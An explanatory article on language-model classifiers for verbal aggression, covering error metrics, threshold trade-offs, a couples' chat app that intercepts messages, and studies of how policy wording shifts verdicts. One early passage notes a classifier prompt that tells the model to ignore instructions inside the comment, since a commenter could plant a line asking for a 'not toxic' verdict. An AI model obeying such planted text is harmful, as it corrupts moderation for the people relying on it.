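# How Reliably Language Models Detect Verbal Aggression: False Alarms on Ordinary Disagreement and Missed Hostility

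## What these classifiers do and how their errors are counted

Verbal aggression is language that attacks a person through insults, threats, contempt or demeaning labels. In ordinary disagreement, someone rejects a claim, choice or request, perhaps very firmly, without attacking the person who made it. Websites and researchers have long used software to find hostile messages, and much of that work is now moving to large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots. A developer gives the model a written definition of aggression and a message, then asks whether the message fits the definition. Some products run this check before delivering a message.

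The software can flag an acceptable message, such as a blunt refusal, or miss a hostile one, such as a sarcastic put-down. How much either mistake matters depends on what happens to flagged messages.

### From a definition to a verdict

A language model assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a text. A developer can turn it into a classifier by writing a prompt that the model should complete with a verdict. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the prompt they use at Meta as an instruction, a policy, and the content to judge, joined end to end. The policy is a written definition of what counts as a violation, often with examples and exceptions.

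The definition can be very short. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a complete prompt for detecting toxic comments that lists six categories, including threats, obscenity and insults, and explains each in a few words. The model must answer only with 1 for toxic or 0 for not toxic. It must also ignore any instructions inside the comment. This is sensible because the comment is part of the same prompt, and its writer could add a line asking for a 0.

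A longer definition can settle hard cases in advance. In *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, Törnberg and Chueri (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score tweets by members of parliament from 0 (civil) to 3 (extremely uncivil). Under their rules, "The policy failed" scores 0 and "The minister is incompetent" scores 2. Mockery without a direct attack usually scores 1, and a tweet that quotes abuse in order to condemn it usually scores 0. When two scores seem plausible, the model must pick the lower one, which makes it more likely to miss hostility.

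Developers can also put a few labelled messages into the prompt, rather than relying on a definition alone. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) states that three to five examples are enough to bring general models close to the performance of specialised ones on some hate-speech benchmarks.

A classifier may answer with a label or a score. ShieldGemma, a moderation model that *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines, turns the probabilities of the words "Yes" and "No" into a single number and reports a violation when that number reaches 0.5. Developers can move this cut-off, called the threshold. Liu and colleagues found that moving it changes little for models that reason in writing before they answer, because the reasoning often already contains the conclusion and the probability of the final answer is then close to 0 or 1. One remedy they describe is to have the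 model reason about the same message several times and average the results.

### Classifiers trained on labelled comments

To train an older classifier, people label thousands of texts according to a policy, and the classifier learns what the flagged texts have in common (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The classifier isn't given the policy itself, so the developer has to retrain it if the policy changes. The gpt-oss-safeguard model reads the policy along with each message, so the developer can edit the policy and run the model again.

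OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained the older way, on tens of thousands of good labels, can outperform its policy-reading model, which can also be slow and expensive to run. Internally, the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that deserves attention, and a reasoning model examines only that content.

The best-known older classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* it will close on December 31, 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service. Their paper, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, points out that Perspective scores a short text without the sender, the target or the earlier conversation. Jigsaw adjusted the scale, which runs from 0 to 1,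 to a collection in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of such comments are toxic in any real forum.

Classifiers that ignore context sometimes mislabel messages. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* gives the example of ToxicBERT, another trained classifier, which treats a figurative "kill you" in a complaint about unwashed dishes as a threat.

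A language model receives the earlier conversation only if the developer includes it in the prompt. Törnberg and Chueri left out the politician's name, party and country so that a party's reputation could not affect the score. Hartmann and colleagues observe that when the definition is in the prompt, whoever writes the prompt now decides what the classifier measures, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they did model versions.

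### Aggression and its neighbours

Researchers usually test for incivility, toxicity or hate speech rather than verbal aggression, which only partly overlaps with them. The messages below are invented examples of neighbours arguing in a group chat about a bicycle shed.

| Term | What it covers | Invented message |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disagreement | Rejecting a claim, choice or request without attacking the person | "No. I won't pay for a shed under my window." |
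| Verbal aggression | An attack on a person | "You're an idiot, and the whole building knows it." |
| Incivility | A rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone | "This plan is garbage. Next." |
| Toxicity | A rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to drive people out of a discussion | "Shut the hell up about the shed, all of you." |
| Hate speech | An attack on people for a characteristic such as religion or ethnic origin | "Don't give the immigrant families a key. People like that steal." |

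The "idiot" message is also uncivil and toxic. The "garbage" message is uncivil, and a toxicity classifier may well flag it, but it attacks a plan, so a detector of verbal aggression should not flag it. The message about the key contains no swear word and insults nobody in the chat. *Beyond Hate* (2026) labels rude tone as incivility and, separately, content such as prejudice or segregation as intolerance. In its data the two often occur together, but each also occurs alone.

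Communication researchers distinguished disagreement from aggression long before language models existed. In *Argumentativeness and Aggressiveness*, DeWine, Nicotera and Parry examined two separate questionnaires, one about attacking another person's position on a controversial topic and one about attacking that person's self-concept. Psychologists have not always kept the two apart. A short aggression questionnaire used in *Longitudinal reciprocal associations between physical exercise and aggressive behavior in adolescents* counts "When I disagree with my friends, I tell them openly" as a sign of verbal aggression. The questionnaire's item about being argumentative was almost unrelated to the rest of the verbal-aggression scale in all three rounds of the survey.

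Because these boundaries are so loose, a classifier's good score on one concept is weak evidence that it can detect another. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) reports that the field often conflates hate speech, harassment, profanity and incivility, which makes results hard to compare. *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025) deliberately uses Perspective's toxicity score to measure incivility in climate posts, on the grounds that both concern language that drives people away. That premise is doubtful, because Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, so at least some toxic content keeps people reading.

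*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compared scores from the Perspective classifier with human ratings of civility, using 219 excerpts from February 2019 transcripts of three American television programmes. The raters found Fox News's Hannity the least civil, then MSNBC's Rachel Maddow Show, then PBS NewsHour. Perspective scored PBS as less civil than MSNBC. It caught the name-calling on Fox, which resembles the online comments it was trained on, but missed the sarcasm on MSNBC. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.51 for excerpts and 0.29 for whole transcripts. These results apply to one trained classifier, not to current language models, but the same problem can affect any classifier that is tested on one kind of text and hostility and then used on another.

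*Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) separates abuse of individuals from abuse of groups, which researchers usually call hate speech. Törnberg and Chueri's definition covers both and counts an attack on a political party or a court the same as an attack on a person. Their results are therefore weak evidence about messages between two partners, where attacks on parties or courts are rare.

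### Counting the errors

Suppose people read 1,000 messages and judge 50 of them aggressive. Errors are counted as if these judgements, called the reference labels, were correct, although people often disagree about such messages. A model then flags 100 of the messages, including 40 of the 50 that people judged aggressive.

| | Aggressive | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
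| Passed | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 60 acceptable messages that the model flagged are false positives. The 10 aggressive messages that it passed are false negatives. Three rates follow.

- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are aggressive: 40 of 100, or 40%.
- Recall is the share of aggressive messages that the model flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that the model flags: 60 of 950, or 6.3%.

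The same 60 mistakes look more serious when measured by precision than by false-positive rate. A company could truthfully advertise that its product doesn't flag almost 94% of acceptable messages, even though six in ten of the warnings its customers see are wrong. Precision also falls as aggressive messages become rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

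F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / 1.20 = 0.53

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It lies closer to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, though few real uses call for that.

Plain accuracy is worse than useless here. The model is right about 930 of the 1,000 messages, or 93%, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 950. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. The model flags 10% of messages and the people label 5% as aggressive. If the flags fell at random, model and people would agree on "aggressive" for 0.5% of messages (0.10 × 0.05) and on "acceptable" for 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95), or 86% in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

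kappa = (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.50

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle several labellers and missing labels. *Fine-grained Verbal Attack Detection via a Hierarchical Divide-and-Conquer Framework* (Zheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's labels with human ones on 200 Chinese comments. The two agreed 94% of the time on whether a comment contained a targeted attack, an untargeted one or none, and correcting for chance gave a kappa of 0.85.

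A model can agree closely with human coders overall and still make one kind of error more often than the other. For a revised version of their study, Törnberg and Chueri ran GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, in May 2026 and checked it against trained human coders on 1,195 tweets. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps on the four-point scale more than small ones. Adjusted to the real mix of tweets, kappa was 0.80, slightly above the 0.77 between two of the coders. For severe incivility, a score of 2 or 3, precision was 0.84, recall 0.65 and F1 0.73. The model missed about a third of the severe tweets, in a sample with an unusually large share of borderline cases. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets from the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 for incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. The tweets and definitions differ, so the gap between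 0.73 and 0.33 does not measure progress from one kind of classifier to the other.

### What each mistake costs

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below shows the model from the worked example, and the other two rows show the same model at invented thresholds.

| Threshold | Flagged | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
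|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 12 | 22 | 70% | 56% | 0.62 |
| Middle | 100 | 60 | 10 | 40% | 80% | 0.53 |
| Loose | 200 | 153 | 3 | 24% | 94% | 0.38 |

The strict setting has the best F1, but the best choice depends on how much harm a missed message does compared with a false alarm. If one missed message does as much harm as two false alarms, the strict setting does the least total harm. If it does as much harm as ten, the middle setting does the least, with total harm equal to 160 false alarms, against 232 for strict and 183 for loose. Above about thirteen, the loose setting does the least. Liu and colleagues similarly chose their threshold to meet a target for precision and recall or for cost, using a validation set (labelled examples separate from the training and final test data).

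When the software privately prompts the sender, a false alarm wastes a few seconds and causes some irritation, but the sender can still send the message. A miss has the same result as not using the software. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* cites earlier research in which prompts and similar interruptions reduced offensive language. A fairly loose threshold is defensible here, though people may stop reading the warnings when three in four are wrong.

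Blocking a message is harsher than showing a prompt because a false positive suppresses an acceptable message, possibly an urgent one or a plain refusal that the recipient needed to hear. If the classifier misses an insult, the recipient receives it. Unless the sender can override the block, the threshold for blocking should be much stricter than for a prompt.

A report to an employer puts a named person at risk of discipline. In the worked example, 60 of 100 reported messages would be acceptable, and even at the strict setting 12 of 40 would be. None of the three settings is good enough for automatic reporting, so someone would have to read each message in context before reporting it. Misses can also do harm, because a colleague may remain a target, but that colleague can still complain directly.

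In a research statistic no single message matters much, and the danger is a wrong total. The example model flags 10% of messages when 5% are aggressive, which doubles the apparent rate. A researcher who knows the model's recall and false-positive rate can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate) = (0.100 − 0.063) / (0.800 − 0.063) = 5%

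The correction works only if the error rates are the same in every group and period being compared. Törnberg and Chueri checked this and found that, for radical-right tweets, the model missed severe content in 13.5% of cases and wrongly flagged it in 6.4%, so they probably underestimate how uncivil those parties are. When they repeated the analysis with a smaller open classifier, it labeled 8.0% of tweets as severe, compared with 5.1% for GPT-4.1, but the upward trend over time appeared with both.

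Errors are harder to correct for when the classifier changes partway through a study. Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers who rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of Perspective and found that the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Anyone using Perspective to track hostility over those years could have reported a decline caused by the software update.

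## A couples' chat app that intercepts messages

SpeakSoftly is an experimental chat app for couples. A language model checks every message before delivery, and if it judges one aggressive, the app shows the sender a private pop-up. In *SpeakSoftly*, Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe building the app and testing it with couples between June and September 2025. They include the full instructions they gave the model, so anyone can check a message against the definition of aggression, but they do not report how often the model was wrong.

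### From the send button to the pop-up

When a user presses send, the app holds the message and passes it to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model that the researchers chose partly because it responds quickly. If the model finds no verbal aggression, the partner receives the message at once. Otherwise, the sender sees the pop-up and can rewrite the message or press "skip" to send the original. The app never sends a rewrite on its own, and the partner does not see the pop-up.

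The researchers built three versions, which they call modes. Basic Reminder shows only a fixed warning that it has detected verbal aggression. Neutral Guide explains what is wrong with the message and suggests another wording in a professional tone. Empathetic Guide does the same in the voice of a friend, with emojis, and gives the sender a thumbs-up and a point for revising an intercepted message. Both Guide modes also have a button that asks the model to analyse the last 20 messages and suggest what the partners feel and need.

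In the guided modes, one prompt covers both detection and advice. The model either writes advice or returns a fixed phrase meaning it found nothing. It gives no score, so developers who wanted stricter or more lenient detection would have to reword the definition rather than adjust a threshold.

### The method behind the definition

The definition comes from Nonviolent Communication (NVC), a method that the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg developed for expressing a grievance without blame. It has four components. One of the messages that SpeakSoftly intercepted complained that the partner hadn't said a thing all day, and the replacement that the model suggested, which Chan and colleagues reproduce, goes through the components in order:

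- Observation, meaning what happened, without any evaluation: "I noticed you haven't mentioned your plans today."
- Feeling: the sender is "a bit worried".
- Need: the sender needs to know that the partner is okay.
- Request, meaning a specific action that the partner is free to refuse: would the partner briefly describe the day?

NVC rules out much more than aggression. A University of New Mexico teaching handout, *Nonviolent Communication*, lists blame, insults, put-downs, labels, criticism and comparison as moralistic judgements that block compassion. Even praise can break the rules. In an early trial, described in *Generative AI trial for nonviolent communication mediation*, Kato (2023) gave ChatGPT a few example sentences for each component of NVC, had it revise five more, and rated the results as good, neutral or bad. ChatGPT changed "My father is a good person" to "My father is a person",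 and Kato rated the revision good because the deleted word was an evaluation. It left "My son often does not brush his teeth" unchanged, which Kato marked down because "often" is vague.

Kato concluded that the approach had potential but was not yet practical, and found the chatbot weakest on requests. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, since it used a 2023 model and a handful of textbook sentences, and it tested rewriting rather than detection. But it does show that a detector that flagged every departure from NVC would intercept compliments. Chan and colleagues guard against this by instructing the model to follow a principle of "minimum necessary intervention" and by describing acceptable messages as "the vast majority of cases".

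### The definition, clause by clause

Under all three prompts, the model should intercept "direct personal judgments, labeling, commands, or accusations" aimed at the partner. The Basic Reminder and Neutral Guide prompts add "very obvious sarcasm and taunts intended to hurt".

The examples of **personal judgements and labels** are "You are just selfish" and "You are useless". Both attack the person, so this part of the definition matches the usual meaning of verbal aggression, but it is still not easy to apply consistently. Chan and colleagues drew a mock-up of the interface with two fictional users, in which the app intercepts "Alright, stop being unreasonable". Earlier in the same chat, it lets through a message telling the partner to stop being passive-aggressive. The mock-up isn't evidence of how the model behaves, but the two messages have the same form, and the definition gives no basis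 for treating them differently.

**Commands.** The only example of a command is "You must listen to me", and the Empathetic Guide prompt leaves it out. Couples constantly send each other imperatives, such as "Call me when you land", and few people would call these aggressive. The distinction between requests and demands in Nonviolent Communication (NVC) could help here. *4 components of NVC*, by the NVC trainers Manske and Manske (2019), says a demand includes a threat of punishment or a promise of reward. A review of Rosenberg's book *Nonviolent Communication* says a request was really a demand if the speaker responds to a refusal by turning aggressive, manipulating or pouting. ORNCC's *Making Effective Requests* adds that even a politely worded request may be a demand, and that often nobody can tell until the listener declines. A detector that runs before delivery has to classify the message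 before the listener can decline.

**Accusations.** None of the prompts gives an example labelled as an accusation or distinguishes false accusations from true ones. Yet both of the real interceptions that Chan and colleagues publish seem to fall under this clause. In one, lightly paraphrased for privacy, the sender assigned a motive to the partner: "You just don't want to reply to me, that's all it is." In the other, the sender complained about the partner's conduct: "you haven't said a single thing all day". Neither message contains an insult, a threat or a demeaning label.

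Both interceptions would probably be false positives if verbal aggression meant attacking the person, but they are correct under the app's own definition. The researchers present them as representative cases, so they evidently want the app to catch such messages. The app's fixed warning, "Verbal aggression detected", therefore does not necessarily mean that the user has insulted anyone.

The sarcasm clause applies only when the sarcasm is very obvious and the sender means to hurt. Both conditions make a miss more likely than a false alarm. Intent is hard to check because the model has to infer it from one line of text.

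The list leaves out threats, even though they came up when the researchers interviewed nine people about their arguments before building the app. Two interviewees described using destructive language in heated moments, including "let's just break up" and dismissive replies such as "whatever". One of them regularly threatened to leave so that her partner would take her seriously. Neither phrase is plainly a judgement, label, command or accusation, so the written definition gives the model little basis for intercepting either. The model might still do so from its general knowledge of NVC.

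The definition also includes five well-chosen examples of acceptable messages, which are the same in every prompt. "Hey, I'm not going" covers a plain refusal. "You'll be the death of me one day, hmph!" covers the kind of figure of speech that the older classifier ToxicBERT misclassified as a threat. The other three are two affectionate or apologetic messages and one about feeling tired and low. No prompt lists disagreement or a complaint about something the partner did as acceptable, though these are among the most common things people will write in an app built for arguments. The Basic Reminder prompt comes closest to including disagreement, with "normal statements", and the Empathetic Guide prompt comes closest to including complaints, with the sender's "own grievances".

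### Messages the wording does not settle

The messages in this table are invented. The last two columns give a plain reading of the prompts, not the output of any model.

| Message | Kind | Basic Reminder and Neutral Guide | Empathetic Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Call the landlord today. I can't do it from work." | Blunt request | Arguably a command, though much milder than the example | Arguably a command, with no example to compare |
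| "You promised to pay the electricity bill. They cut us off this morning." | Justified complaint | An accusation, even if it is true | An accusation, but also a grievance, which the prompt allows |
| "I asked my sister to check the form. It needed someone careful." | Quiet insult | No direct judgement or obvious sarcasm, so likely to pass | Likely to pass |
| "Home before midnight! Should I alert the newspapers?" | Sarcasm | Likely to be stopped if the model thinks it is meant to hurt | No sarcasm clause, and the prompt allows joking |

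The app could wrongly flag the blunt request and the complaint, and miss the quiet insult. More context would help with all three, but the printed detection prompts supply only the two users' names and the message. The 20-message history is for the separate advice button. Each call to Gemini is also independent, so nothing carries over from earlier messages to show whether the partner did promise to pay the bill or ruined the previous form. *Words Like Knives*, by Shen, Yerukola and colleagues, uses NVC to test how much such background about a relationship affects the judgments of people and models.

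The sarcastic message also points to a problem with the experiment. Because the modes use different definitions, one could stop a message that another would deliver. Only the Basic Reminder prompt lists requests for communication as acceptable, and only the Empathetic Guide prompt lists joking. Chan and colleagues designed the modes to differ in tone and in how much help they give, and they interpret the results in those terms. But participants may also have seen fewer pop-ups, or received more sarcasm, in Empathetic Guide than in the other modes. The paper doesn't report the interception counts needed to check this.

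### The trial with couples

Chan and colleagues recruited 21 couples who often had text arguments involving verbal aggression. Three couples withdrew, and the researchers excluded five more people whose screens were too small, which left 31 people for the main analysis. Each couple held four discussions of up to 16 minutes, at least a day apart. They had one discussion without any intervention, as a baseline, and one in each mode. The topics were real disagreements between the partners. The researchers removed the mildest and most explosive topics, so that the average intensity was a little over 12 out of 21 in every condition.

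After each discussion, participants filled in a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the median score for each condition, with a p-value where a mode did significantly better than the baseline. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the mode had no effect, corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Self-rated outcome | Baseline | Basic Reminder | Neutral Guide | Empathetic Guide |
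|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and interaction | 5.00 | 5.29 | 5.71 (p = .012) | 5.71 (p = .002) |
| Self-reflection and empathy | 5.17 | 5.50 | 5.83 | 6.00 (p = .008) |
| Closeness after the discussion | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.67 (p = .047) | 5.67 (p = .004) |
| Overall effectiveness | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 (p = .017) |

Both guided modes, Empathetic Guide and Neutral Guide, beat the baseline on behaviour, but Basic Reminder, which only gives a warning, did not. Chan and colleagues conclude that an interruption alone is not enough and that people need advice on what to write instead. That is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. Empathetic Guide scored significantly higher than Basic Reminder on behaviour (p = .003), while Neutral Guide did not. The prompts also blur the contrast in tone between the two guides, because the researchers describe Neutral Guide as objective and robotic, yet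 its prompt asks twice for an "empathetic tone".

With no intervention, the median behaviour score was already 5 out of 7, on the positive side of the scale. Four of the seven behaviour questions ask whether the respondent's own aggression, or the partner's, has become less severe or less frequent. Couples may behave better when they know that researchers will read the chat, or they may give the answers they think researchers want. Some of the improvement in later sessions could also come from practice if the baseline always came first. Chan and colleagues' timeline shows that order, with only the three modes rotating, but their text describes a random order for all the conditions.

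Seven of the couples then used the app for four weeks in their own arguments. The researchers ran no significance tests on this phase because the group was so small. They relied on interviews, in which some participants said they preferred Neutral Guide for real arguments because they had no patience for long, warm messages when they were angry. Couples could use another app for any argument they considered too private. That was the right choice ethically, but it means some of the most sensitive exchanges never reached the detector.

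### Why better ratings do not measure accuracy

Measuring the detector's accuracy would require reference labels for a sample of both intercepted and delivered messages. Chan and colleagues report no such labels, nor do they give precision, recall, the number of wrong interceptions or the total number of interceptions. They write that language models can effectively identify verbal aggression in complex conflicts, but the source they cite for this is a general overview of language models.

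The questionnaire cannot fill the gap, because neither partner can see all the errors. When the detector misses an insult, no pop-up appears, so the sender has no reason to notice. The recipient reads the insult but cannot tell whether the model missed it or the sender pressed "skip". The sender does see false positives, but is in the middle of an argument and may be a poor judge of whether a pop-up is fair.

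Some senders accepted the app's judgment. One participant had not thought a message too harsh, but avoided such phrases after the app warned that it could weigh heavily on their partner. The app may have caught something the sender had overlooked, or it may equally have raised a false alarm and taught someone to stop writing acceptable sentences. The participant would be just as satisfied in either case, so their satisfaction doesn't show whether the warning was correct.

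Revisions are also weak evidence that an interception was correct, because Empathetic Guide awards points for rewriting an intercepted message whether or not it was hostile. One participant reported wanting to collect more thumbs-ups. Chan and colleagues argue that people rebuilt their messages in their own words rather than copying the suggestions, but in one of their two published examples the message sent is identical to the suggestion, and in the other it is the suggestion's first sentence. Paraphrasing for privacy may have removed small differences, but the examples suggest that a sender may revise just because a polished alternative is on the screen.

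An invented example shows how far ratings and accuracy can diverge. Suppose a couple sends 100 messages, five of them aggressive. One detector intercepts ten messages, including four of the aggressive ones, for a recall of 80% and a precision of 40%. Another intercepts four, including two of the aggressive ones, for a recall of 40% and a precision of 50%. The couple might well prefer the second detector because it interrupts them less than half as often, even though it misses three aggressive messages instead of one. If its pop-ups also gave better advice, it could score higher on every survey question.

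The mix of messages in the trial was also unusual, because one participant typed the aggressive language of real fights to see what the app would suggest. Open insults like these are the easiest for a detector to catch, so they make it look useful without testing it on harder messages.

Newer models may do better. Chan and colleagues note that the models available in 2025 were weaker than later ones, and Google Cloud's *model versions* lists a newer Flash-Lite model, Gemini 3.1, released in May 2026. The paper includes no rerun on a newer model. A stronger model might recognise more subtle insults, but it would still be given a definition that omits threats and a message without the conversation that preceded it. The original detector can still be tested, because Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as still available to developers. The researchers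 also stored the chats, so they could label a sample if the participants' consent allows it.

### How much a wrong interception matters

Chan and colleagues have a good case that false alarms and missed hostility do little direct harm in this app, because it shows the pop-up only to the sender, who can override it. They kept the pop-up private because they worried that a visible mediator would act as a referee and give the couple something new to fight about. They also regard the delay as useful in itself because it gives an angry person time to reconsider, and many participants described calming down when the pop-up appeared.

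However, if the delay comes too often, people may stop reading the pop-ups. At the 6.3% false-positive rate of the earlier worked example, someone who sent 50 acceptable messages during an argument would see about three mistaken pop-ups, which may be enough to make them stop. Five participants already said that the longer Empathetic Guide text was easy to ignore in a heated moment.

A mistaken pop-up would also tell the person whose partner forgot the electricity bill that their fair complaint is verbal aggression and should have included their own feelings and needs. One participant said the intervention prompted the question "Am I being too harsh on my partner?" That question is healthy for someone who has just written an insult, but it could lead someone whose partner regularly mistreats them to stay quiet. The study cannot show how often that happens, because the questionnaire has no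 item about holding back something that needed saying. Another participant worried that detailed suggestions could make people "lose our own words, thoughts, and personality in communication".

Chan and colleagues suggest that similar tools might help coworkers, or parents and children who argue over homework, but call these uses speculative until someone tests them. The argument that the stakes are low would not automatically apply there, because it depends on the "skip" button and on nobody else seeing the pop-up. If an employer could read a log of intercepted messages, a blunt "Send me the figures by noon" might be recorded as violent language, and pressing "skip" would look like further misconduct.

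## How the wording of the definition changes the verdicts

SpeakSoftly's definition omits threats and does not clearly permit complaints. Its developers could fix both gaps by editing a few sentences, and this ease is the main attraction of putting a written policy in a prompt. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the ease is misleading, because a community's rules depend on people who discuss hard cases and hear appeals. They did not test this by running any community's rules through a model or comparing its verdicts with those of moderators. Other researchers have measured how much the wording affects a model's verdicts.

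### The same sentences under seven definitions

The most direct test is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026). Dragomir gave 3,728 sentences to two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, under seven definitions of hate speech, changing only the definition in the prompt. The sentences come from an extended version of HateCheck, a test collection in which each sentence tests one difficulty, such as a slur, a negated stereotype or a quoted insult. Of the 3,728 sentences, 2,563 are labelled hateful and 1,165 acceptable.

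The table gives the results for four of the definitions.

| Definition | Llama: acceptable sentences flagged | Llama: hateful sentences missed | Qwen: acceptable sentences flagged | Qwen: hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (explicit abuse of a protected group) | 43% | 3% | 31% | 5% |
| Restrictive (explicit endorsement of harm, exclusion or negative judgement, with exceptions) | 36% | 7% | 23% | 7% |
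| Based on Reddit's policy | 32% | 6% | 28% | 3% |
| Based on Croatian criminal law | 47% | 2% | 21% | 18% |

Llama's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86% under all seven definitions, but the balance between false positives and misses changed much more. The Croatian definition gave Llama its highest rate of false positives and its lowest rate of misses, while it gave Qwen its lowest rate of false positives and its highest rate of misses. A developer who tunes a definition on one model could therefore get the opposite effect after switching to another.

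Dragomir did not relabel HateCheck's sentences to fit each definition, so some of these errors may be correct under the definition the model was given. The Croatian definition, for example, concerns public incitement to violence or hatred, and some of the sentences that Qwen "missed" may be contemptuous remarks that it does not cover. The figures show how much the wording changed the verdicts, but they are a less reliable measure of how closely the models followed each definition.

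Rewording the definition did not correct every error. Qwen was right under every definition for 74% of the sentences and wrong under every definition for 6% (228 sentences). In 135 of those 228, the writer quoted or mentioned hateful language to condemn it, as in "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." Both models are small and date from 2024, so current models may do better on such sentences.

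### Longer rules or worked examples

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller policy helps newer models, including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6. They collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled each post as safe or unsafe, and a third settled disagreements.

The researchers split the policy into three parts: 242 words describing the labels, 1,574 words of principles, and 1,198 words of detailed rules and exceptions. Each model classified the posts using the label descriptions alone, then with one or both of the other parts added.

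When given only the labels, the models flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 with the full policy reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for GPT-5.6 and 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation. About two in three of GPT-5.6's flags were wrong (31% precision). Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were unsafe, so a few different verdicts would change these scores noticeably.

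The gain may also have little to do with aggression, since much of it could come from clearer rules about sexual and violent pictures. Majumdar and colleagues took the detailed rules from Hive, the company whose software applies labels such as nudity and graphic media, because Bluesky does not publish the rules that its human moderators follow. Those moderators apply the labels "rude", "threat" and "intolerance".

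When Majumdar and colleagues added text to one policy, 95–96% of each model's verdicts stayed the same. This figure overstates the models' stability, because most posts are harmless under any wording. If a model flags 80 of 1,000 posts under one version of a policy and only 40 of those 80 under the next, 96% of its verdicts are unchanged, but half of its flags are gone. The added text did not revise what the policy prohibited, and the researchers describe the effect of real policy changes as an open question.

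They also tried replacing the detailed policy with past decisions. The models received ten posts that Bluesky had moderated under each label, plus ten safe posts, and had to generalise from them. The researchers chose the moderated posts in three ways:

- at random;
- by typicality, taking the posts closest to the average for each label;
- by similarity to the post under review.

Typical examples worked best. With them, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.59, almost the same as with the full policy, but at 2.7 times the cost. For GPT-5.6, the cost was 32 times as high. Gemma 4, an open model, flagged text much more readily, which raised its recall from 67% to 92% but lowered its precision from 42% to 31%.

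When the examples in the prompt were chosen for their similarity to the post being judged, the models flagged too much, especially as "rude". This is plausibly because a borderline post looks like a violation when it appears among ten similar violations, even if the moderators would have seen a difference. A prompt for detecting aggression therefore needs examples of firm disagreement that resemble insults, as well as the insults themselves.

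The labels on examples reflect the policy in force when they were assigned. If a community later decides to allow blunt criticism of proposals, a developer who uses written rules can add a sentence saying so, but one who uses examples has to find every example that contradicts the new rule and relabel or remove it.

### Deciding by past cases alone

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, take the written policy out of the decision altogether. Their system, CaseLaw, comes from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, and works in five steps:

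1. A model called NoteCap extracts the riskiest phrases from a post word for word and adds a short statement of its main claim, topic and type of expression.
2. A second model turns this summary into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of past cases.
4. Each of the 16 votes for its own label, provided that it is similar enough to the new post. The developers set the required similarity separately for each case.
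5. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough to vote, a person decides.

Rewording the policy has no effect on CaseLaw until someone relabels the cases. Its verdicts are also very repeatable. When Lu and colleagues had NoteCap summarize the same posts five times, the five closest cases never changed. With summaries by GPT-6.1, the closest cases changed for about 12% of safe posts and 8% of unsafe ones.

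The researchers tested a policy change on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. New exemptions then changed the correct level for 10,000 posts. The table shows precision and recall averaged over the four levels.

| Method | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 85% | 83% | 84% | 83% |
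| Model trained on labelled posts | 77% | 65% | 77% | 66% |
| Model given examples with their old labels | 65% | 54% | 65% | 54% |
| Model given policy information and no examples | 50% | 46% | 50% | 46% |

CaseLaw was the most accurate method and lost the least accuracy when the policy changed, but the comparison favours it. It received new labels for the affected cases, while the model with fixed examples kept the old labels and so continued to follow the old policy. The result is better evidence for updating the examples than for deciding by vote.

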